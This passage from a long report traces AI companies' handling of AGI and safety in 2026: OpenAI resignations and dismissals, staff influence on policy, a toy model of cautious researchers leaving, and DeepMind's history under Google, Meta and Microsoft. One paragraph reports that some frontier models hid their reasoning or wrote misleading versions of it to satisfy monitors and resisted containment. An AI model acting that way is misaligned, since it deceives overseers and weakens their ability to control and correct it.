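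David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, saying the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

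Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's main objection, that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. The comparison with nuclear power fits because a plant's operators can't wait for a meltdown to learn which safeguards they need.

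OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. There is no public sign that it made any specific change because Robinson left. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had reported similar public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February, and both companies kept building stronger models.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was.

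The three researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

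Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone whose safety work requires talking to other organisations could break a confidentiality rule while doing it. Either way, the dismissals could discourage their colleagues. If employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, cautious ones will avoid anything similar and tell outside evaluators less. The researchers warned in their letter that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

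They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. The company signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Altman had promised access before the dismissals, so it is unclear whether their letter made any difference.

### Fears about unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training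 new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

The sources are anonymous and "many" is imprecise, so the report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute but not of a majority view. Neither company denied the dispute in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a model to allow for more security.

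Employees who stop a release may not slow development. One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders only products built with them. A company could then keep using those models to build their successors, while fewer outsiders would know what the models could do. Anthropic's spokesperson made the related point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees worried about losing control of a model would also have to win limits on training and internal use, and the public is much less likely to notice if the company breaks those limits.

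### Evidence that employees changed company decisions

The best-documented effect employees have had is on political donations. In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group expected another $25 million from them in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a message Brockman sent to staff in June, saying he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to donate more.

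Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff. Brockman's message to the staff mentions the effect on them, which supports this account. But "forced" may be too strong, because he may have been having doubts before he wrote to them. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and the second donation was due by the end of March.

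Without the donation, Leading the Future still had the first $25 million, plus $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* reports that Leading the Future was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. In July, some OpenAI employees announced that they were raising over $200,000 between them for a rival organisation, the Guardrails Alliance. If their criticism did change Brockman's mind, it deprived Leading the Future of more than a hundred times as much money as they were raising for the Guardrails Alliance.

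The effect on OpenAI's policy positions is harder to establish. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. A spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate inside OpenAI" but said the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing.

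These explanations overlap, since researchers run the tests and tell executives what the results mean. In 2026 staff pressure and alarming results arrived together, along with a public backlash against AI. Their effects would be easier to separate if staff had pressed for a bill without alarming new results, or if OpenAI had changed its position on new results without staff pressure. Curi's sources add that companies saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. The employees' claim is plausible but unproven, and any change they achieved was incomplete, since Alex Bores was still accusing OpenAI of fighting mandatory audits in September.

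Some officials in Washington complain that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. After Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year, its researchers also complicated its attempt to make a deal with the department.

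If employees can overturn a company's position, officials and rivals have less reason to rely on its executives' promises. That could make it harder to reach agreements to slow down, as well as deals that cautious employees dislike. But a company that became more worried as its models grew more dangerous would also look inconsistent from outside, even if its staff had no influence.

### Whether to leave

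On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that a good researcher usually makes a company more capable, whatever they think about the race. People who leave can speak more freely. They can also work for governments or outside evaluators, which need people who know how frontier models are made.

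Leaving also protects people from slowly adjusting their beliefs to fit their job. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues gave them the role of in-house dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. The same could happen to Hubinger. Anthropic could point to his frankness as a sign of its openness and still train the next model.

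Employees who stay can change things outsiders can't, such as how a company monitors its training runs, and they are among the first to know when something goes wrong. The Brookings commentary describes technical staff as society's first and last line of defence, partly because they can act much faster than legislators. It suggests that employees organise to gain more influence, for instance by pressing for a representative on the board or a council that advises executives. Anthropic's staff already have a limited say over one director.

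Hirschman also saw a trap in staying to prevent something worse. The more harm an organisation does, the more its dissenters feel they are needed, so their reason for staying grows along with their reason for leaving. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign, and telling somebody outside the company.

The effect of a resignation depends largely on the employee's job. Coxon's work on pretraining made models more capable, so by staying he would have helped with what he opposed. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose the leader of its alignment research. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, had a job more like Coxon's. The effect also depends on how easily the company can replace the employee. If Anthropic quickly found another pretraining researcher as good as Coxon, his departure barely slowed it, and most of the good he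 did by leaving came from what he said when he left.

### How departures change a workforce

An example with invented numbers shows how leaving one at a time can weaken the people who stay. A company has 100 researchers, 40 of them cautious about AI. Each year 25 per cent of the cautious researchers and 5 per cent of the others leave. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and one in five replacements is cautious.

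In the first year, 10 cautious researchers and 3 others leave. The 13 replacements include 2.6 cautious people on average, so the company ends the year with 30 + 2.6 = 32.6, or about 33. If *C* is the number of cautious researchers in one year, the number in the next is

0.75*C* + 0.2 × [0.25*C* + 0.05 × (100 − *C*)] = 0.79*C* + 1.

The number falls to about 16 after five years. It stops falling when *C* = 0.79*C* + 1, which gives *C* = 1/0.21, or about 5. Like the railway, the company loses the people most likely to complain, even if nobody dismisses dissenters or sets out to hire compliant people.

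The table shows what happens when some of the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Cautious share after one year | Cautious share eventually |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 5% |
| The company doubles in size every year | 26% | 17% |
| Half of new recruits are cautious | 37% | 17% |
| The cautious leave at 5%, like everyone else | 39% | 20% |
| Half of recruits are cautious, and the cautious leave at 5% | 41% | 50% |
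| Each year 20% of the others who stay become cautious | 44% | 50% |

Hiring more cautious people and keeping them longer together reverse the decline, as does persuading enough of the people who stay. Hiring alone is not enough if cautious employees keep leaving five times as fast as their colleagues, and keeping them longer is not enough if new recruits are less cautious than the existing staff. Persuasion may be more realistic, since events in 2026 changed some prominent people's minds, but nobody has published figures on how many researchers become more or less cautious each year.

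The example also counts only people, so it doesn't measure their influence. One resignation that frightens executives into changing the company's rules could do more than several years of quiet objection, and executives may make concessions to keep the cautious researchers they still have. About 35 cautious researchers leave in the first five years of the basic example. If some of them join regulators or outside evaluators such as METR, outside scrutiny of the company will be better informed, though fewer employees will raise objections internally.

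## An AGI laboratory inside an established company: Google and DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic started with a belief about AGI and developed products later. Google already had one of the world's most profitable businesses when it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI but did not want a single company to control it. The founders tried unsuccessfully for about seven years to get a legal guarantee that no single company would.

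### The sale and its conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written his thesis on machine superintelligence. The founders planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which gave investors little idea of when they would see a return. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a feature on the struggle to control the laboratory. Thiel was more impatient than most AGI advocates. He had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, would take too long to arrive.

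Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The feature puts the price at $600 million, while tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, puts it at $650 million. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power, and he negotiated conditions meant to keep DeepMind separate from its new owner, including a ban on military use of its technology and the creation of an ethics board. The feature describes a secret agreement under which this board, not Google, would control any AGI DeepMind built.

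That account comes from an anonymous source, and neither company has published the agreement. If it is accurate, the board's main power depended on someone deciding that DeepMind had built AGI, which is hard because people disagree so much about the definition. Until then Google had an owner's ordinary rights. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, and that Musk took part. A few months later he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

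DeepMind's work in medicine was an early test of its separation from Google. It had built an app for British hospitals using the records of about 1.6 million patients, and Suleyman promised in 2016 that the data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. In 2018 Google took over the team that made the app, and DeepMind's independent review panel ceased to exist. Google said the hospitals still controlled the data, but patients who had relied on DeepMind being separate from Google had no say when this changed.

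### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure. Business Insider reported in 2021 that they had told staff about the plan at a 2017 retreat in Scotland and hoped to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a duty to the wider world. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-off and a structure used by non-profit groups among the options. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, the managers wanted the change because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

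Google ended the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told the staff on a video call. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that this was one of several moves by large technology companies to tighten their control of AI.

DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan the same year. It made its first profit in 2020, but all of its revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google as its customer, funder and supplier of computing power, and Google would have been paying for research it no longer controlled. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had formal control of their company but little practical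 power, and DeepMind's founders lacked even formal control. If they had resigned and taken their researchers with them, they would have had to raise hundreds of millions of pounds a year for a company with no products.

Mallaby also says that Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat Jim Simons, the mathematician behind one of the most successful funds in history (TBPN Digest, *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'*, 2026). Whatever Hassabis's main reason for building the fund, having its own income would have strengthened DeepMind's bargaining position.

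Hassabis stayed after the talks failed. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, suggests why. Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who commands humanity's fleet against an alien species, and wants a pivotal role in the meeting of two kinds of intelligence. That ambition would give him a strong reason to stay where the computers are. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so he is well informed about Hassabis's motives and probably gives a good deal of weight to Hassabis's own explanation of them.

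### Google's other laboratory

Google already had an AI laboratory, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean and others had started in California. For nine years, Google ran Brain and DeepMind as separate laboratories.

| | Google Brain | DeepMind before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Started inside Google in 2011 | Started as an independent company in 2010 |
| Goal | Better machine learning, for research and for Google's products | AGI |
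| Best-known work | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Publication | Many conference papers and free software such as TensorFlow | Fewer, larger results, often in the journal *Nature* |
| Ties to products | Close: translation, speech recognition, search | Loose: synthetic voices, cooling for data centres |

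Google DeepMind's own history of Brain also lists an image generator, a robot that takes instructions from a language model, and tools for people with speech impairments. Few of these projects required anyone to believe in AGI. Yet the transformer, which Brain's researchers published in 2017 for anyone to use, did more to bring AGI talk into the mainstream than anything DeepMind had built. OpenAI based its language models on the transformer. DeepMind, which aimed at AGI, had put more of its effort into games and science, where it could measure progress exactly.

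### Why Google held back its chatbots

By January 2020 researchers at Brain had a chatbot called Meena that could talk about almost anything. Its successor, LaMDA, followed in 2021. Two of the people behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for a public release and left to found a chatbot company when Google refused. DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it described in September 2022. Sparrow followed a set of rules and cited evidence, but people who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

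The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives told the researchers the chatbots did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The chatbots did make things up and could repeat prejudices from their training data. These are real harms, but they have little to do with the fear that people might lose control of AGI.

Dean gave a different reason at a staff meeting in December 2022, when he said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up. People trust Google for facts, so a false answer does more damage to its reputation. Meta had faced this risk in November, when it withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after putting it online, because users had shown how easily it wrote convincing nonsense.

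Google also had search revenue to protect. Advertising on search and related services brought in about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Losing 5 per cent of that revenue to a chatbot would have cost Google about $8 billion a year. OpenAI had no such revenue to lose. But once a rival's chatbot was taking searches from Google, Google could no longer protect that revenue by holding back its own chatbot.

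Google's behaviour after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 helps to separate the three concerns. Less than four months later, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public, using a version of LaMDA. The technology still made things up. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Revenue and competition seem to have been the main reasons for the change, since the system had not become much safer over the winter but waiting had become a much greater risk to the business. This suggests that Google had found it easier to act on concern for safety when caution did the business little harm.

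Google could give false answers to many people who had never tried ChatGPT. A defender of Google would have trouble excusing this with the reasoning behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that a second product adds little misuse once a rival has released the first.

### Emergency and merger

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022. The New York Times reported that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review the plans, and that a company presentation described a faster ethical review process and a need to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard before its release had begged the company not to launch it, and that one called it "worse than useless".

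Hassabis took the competition just as seriously, and according to Mallaby his reaction to ChatGPT was "This is war". But in January 2023 he was publicly warning against moving fast and breaking things. Anthropic's founders had also wanted to compete while worrying about moving too fast.

In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. According to TBPN Digest, he ran the new unit using the "strike team", a method from the video game industry. He moved researchers from projects they had chosen themselves onto shared code with a defined goal, and within two and a half years Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 did so well that OpenAI declared its own code red in late 2025.

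Researchers at both laboratories lost some freedom to publish. Dean told staff in early 2023 that Google would share its findings only after it had turned them into products, according to the Washington Post. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that strategically important papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. DeepMind's staff lost some of the academic life that had attracted many of them, but the restrictions also slowed the spread of techniques that rivals could use, which people worried about a race might welcome.

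Hassabis now ran Google's most important technical project but did not control how the company released it. The Gemini chatbot drew ridicule in early 2024 for its offensive answers, and he had to restore his team's morale. Victor wrote in *Google's Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push* that Hassabis had everything an AI leader could need except control. That October, Google moved the team that makes the Gemini app into DeepMind, which gave Hassabis more authority over the product and more responsibility for its sales.

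### Brin and the sixty-hour week

In February 2025 Brin sent the people working on Gemini a memo, which the New York Times obtained. "The final race to A.G.I. is afoot", he wrote, and Google could win it if staff "turbocharged" their efforts. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity and complained about colleagues who did the bare minimum. He also wanted engineers to write more of their code with Google's own AI, because he thought AI that improved itself would lead to AGI. The Verge reported that he objected to products full of "filters and punts" and wanted Google to trust its users more.

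The memo did not change Google's formal rules on attendance. But Brin and Page hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares, so staff had reason to treat Brin's advice as more than a suggestion. The memo was also a complete reversal of the caution of 2021. Brin was using AGI as an argument for speed, and he believed in AI self-improvement. Many people at DeepMind shared that belief, though some of them feared what self-improvement would bring.

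One engineer who spoke to Nolan in 2026 had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant crunch "usually doesn't work that well", because people burn out. By then, Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Brin wasn't solely to blame, and some staff admired how closely he worked with them. Three engineers blamed the delays mainly on Google's failure to prioritize coding in mid-2025, and one of them said the company had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If they are right, Google's focus on its main business diverted the laboratory from coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, even while Brin was telling staff to win the race to AGI.

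### The laboratory loses its chief executive

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily management of the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. No one inherited Hassabis's former title. Dean left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports Dean's comment that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that don't serve its financial interests alone.

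Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu promised "absolute intention and velocity". Some employees saw a further loss of independence, and three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California. Google denied this and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy.

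Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, explaining that Google needs to catch up in coding, while Hassabis thinks other research, such as models that simulate the world, matters more for his long-term goal. This would mean Google replaced an AGI advocate with a manager who would build what customers wanted, although Kavukcuoglu also talks about AGI and had already been more involved than Hassabis in recent releases. The two men seem to differ more over what to build next than over whether AGI is coming.

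By then, the condition against military use no longer held. In February 2025, Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal and resigned in June, and colleagues in London began campaigning for a union. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, so an independent DeepMind might have signed one too. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

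Hassabis has since looked for influence outside the company. The same post describes his proposal for an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers.

### The safety framework and the late model card

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it since. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without stronger protections. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google also looks for signs that a model might undermine human control. It tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a critical level. If a model reaches one, Google must guard the model's weights more closely and, before a general release, write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has made the risk acceptable. Since September 2025,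 Google has also reviewed large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Google has qualified these duties much as OpenAI and Anthropic qualified theirs. It wrote in the 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google's own executives also judge whether a safety case is good enough, and since 2021 they have held most of the seats on the body that reviews DeepMind's work.

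Outsiders need published test results to check any of this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised to publish such information at a summit in Seoul the year before, and had accepted a similar code from the G7 countries. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Anybody could use the model, but Google considered the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its promise.

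The tests were fairly reassuring, because the model had improved at some dangerous tasks but had not reached a critical level. The public could not have known that during the weeks when the model was available without a model card. California's SB 53 has since partly removed the ambiguity about experimental releases by requiring large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it.

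### Is Gemini improving itself?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

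A month later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was speaking in a Financial Times interview that موريس (2026) presents under the headline *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: Our AI models develop themselves").

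The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. As an illustration, suppose AI needs no human time for 12 per cent of code changes and halves the time people spend on the other 88 per cent. Programming then takes 44 per cent as long as before, so programmers work more than twice as fast. But suppose programming accounts for only a quarter of the time research takes, and waiting for experiments and computing power accounts for the rest. The whole project then takes

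75% + 25% × 0.44 = 86%

of the time it used to, and research goes about 16 per cent faster. An engineer would call that a major change, while somebody looking at a noisy index could easily miss it. AI might also be making up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened as improvements became harder to find.

Kavukcuoglu was partly talking about how often Google releases models, which differs from how quickly they improve. Google may also have got more help from AI by late November. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, though Google chose the index and has kept it internal. The company has reasons to play self-improvement up or down, since it impresses investors and alarms regulators.

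### Who changed whom

DeepMind changed Google. In 2014 AGI was the aim of one subsidiary in London, and by 2025 a founder of Google was using that aim to set working hours. Hassabis took charge of the merged laboratory even though Brain had been part of the company longer, worked more closely with its products and had invented the transformer. In a note to staff in August 2026, Pichai wrote of shaping "the future of AGI and science". DeepMind also brought the habit of concentrating large teams on one ambitious goal, which helped Gemini catch up.

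Google changed DeepMind more than DeepMind changed Google, and it did so on matters the founders had cared about enough to negotiate. Google's executives took over the ethical review, the military restriction disappeared, and the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive. Google's ownership can explain its refusal to give DeepMind independence, but competition from ChatGPT can't, because the refusal came 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. In return, DeepMind got enough money and computing power to do its work, and Hassabis may still think the exchange was worth it. Asked in June 2026 how his original plan was going, he told Stanford GSB (2026) that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well".

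Outside competition best explains the timing of Google's other changes. Google had owned both laboratories for nine years without merging them, then did so within five months of ChatGPT's release. It had kept a working chatbot from the public for about three years, then released one within a single winter. The reorganisation of August 2026 came when Gemini was behind again. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capabilities, just short of the leaders. Competition made Google move faster each time, but it did not dictate everything Google gave up for speed, because Google could have merged its laboratories and still kept an independent ethics board.

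Google would probably still have answered ChatGPT without DeepMind, since its Brain team had the models and ChatGPT threatened its search business. But it might have talked less about AGI and put less money into general-purpose research with no obvious customer. DeepMind would have needed another rich backer if Google hadn't bought it, and OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests that backer would have wanted something in return.

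According to the anonymous source, the 2014 agreement said an ethics board would take control from Google when AGI arrived. There is no public sign that the agreement is still in force.

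## Adopting, redefining and doubting AGI: Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google acquired its AGI advocates when it bought DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were also large and profitable before anyone treated AGI as a business plan, but each responded to the idea differently. Meta made AGI a company goal and rebuilt its research around it. Microsoft signed a contract that depended on AGI and then had to settle what the term meant. Amazon put AGI in team names but mostly asked those teams for better products.

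### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun became the director of Meta's AI research division in 2013 and its chief AI scientist later that decade, according to Tom's Hardware. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI. He wanted machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he did not think making language models bigger would achieve this.

LeCun thinks that predicting text is not enough and that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the system takes a particular action. "You can use that for planning", he said in a talk reported by Brown University (2026). For example, before touching anything, a robot clearing a table could compare the likely results of pulling the tablecloth and of lifting the plates one at a time. In another of his examples, which gives Gizmodo's *‘Imagine a Cube Floating in the Air’* its title, people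 can picture a floating cube and rotate it in their heads without using words.

In lectures LeCun has supported this view with two calculations. One concerns data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, so children must learn most of what they know about the physical world in some other way.

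The other calculation is about errors. Suppose each word a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still on course is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent after 100 words and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

The argument about errors has become much less convincing. Models that reason in writing can notice a mistake and go back, and an OpenAI model has proved a Millennium Prize problem, which takes far more than 1,000 words. The argument about data is stronger, but it only shows that children don't learn from text alone. A machine might get the same knowledge from text in a different way, and developers now also train models on images and video.

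At a 2025 MIT symposium, LeCun predicted that world models would be the dominant design within three to five years, and that "nobody in their right mind" would then use language models like today's, according to the Marketing AI Institute. His forecast can be checked by 2030. So far, language models have improved much faster than his argument suggested they would.

### Meta adopts the goal

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would try to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that Meta needed it for the products it wanted to make, and admitted he had no short definition of it. He also thought announcing the goal was important because the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems. The goal was therefore partly a way to recruit from the start, as it had been at OpenAI.

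LeCun stayed, and Meta went on building its Llama language models, which his research division had started. Meta kept competing despite having a famous sceptic as its chief scientist. His scepticism may have left the company less single-minded than rivals whose chief scientists believed in the method.

That changed with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. It fell short of expectations and trailed models from OpenAI and Google. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun, who had answered to the chief product officer, now answered to Wang.

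In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that Meta had "fudged" Llama 4's test results "a little bit", and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had just left Meta and disliked the new division. But the timing of the Scale AI deal, only two months after Llama 4's release, supports his account.

### What Meta paid for researchers

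Zuckerberg recruited for the new division himself. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people could get packages of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

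Zuckerberg also offered recruits access to chips. He told The Information that job candidates used to ask how many people they would manage, but AI researchers wanted to manage as few people and have as many processors as possible. Someone who expects AGI soon has an obvious reason to prefer processors to a large staff.

In 2015 OpenAI used its mission to hire people for less than Facebook, now Meta, would pay. By 2025 Meta had the same goal, but so did its rivals, which had better models, so Meta had to rely on money to recruit. Some researchers left anyway. Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three had already quit the new division, two of them to return to OpenAI.

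In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some in LeCun's old laboratory, but spared the new team building its main models. LeCun announced his departure in November. Quartz contrasts his choice to start again at 65 with being an elder statesman in someone else's laboratory. Smith (2025) reported that his company, AMI Labs, began seeking money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had launched. It raised more than $1 billion within a few months. That is a lot for an untested idea, though LeCun says the industry has invested hundreds of billions in the opposite approach.

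### From open models to closed ones

Meta had published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama models so that anyone could download and modify them. When Zuckerberg announced the AGI goal, he expected to release general intelligence the same way. In a July 2024 essay, he argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that they keep Meta from depending on a rival's technology.

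A year later, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the new division released its first model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In December 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) lists Meta among the companies that build closed models, but notes that it has also built open ones.

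Safety is a good reason for the change because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg had said in April 2024, well before Llama 4, that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made doing so irresponsible. But Meta had just spent billions on catching up, and an open release would have given the result to its competitors. Either reason would have been enough, and nothing Meta has published shows which one led to the change.

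By late 2026 Meta was still pursuing the kind of model LeCun had rejected, but some of its leaders had begun to voice caution. Shengjia Zhao, the division's chief scientist, signed the July letter on pacing, and in November Wang objected to handing society over to AI.

### Microsoft's fear of falling behind

On June 12, 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject "Thoughts on OpenAI". It became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes the email as four pages of worry about how far ahead the competition was.

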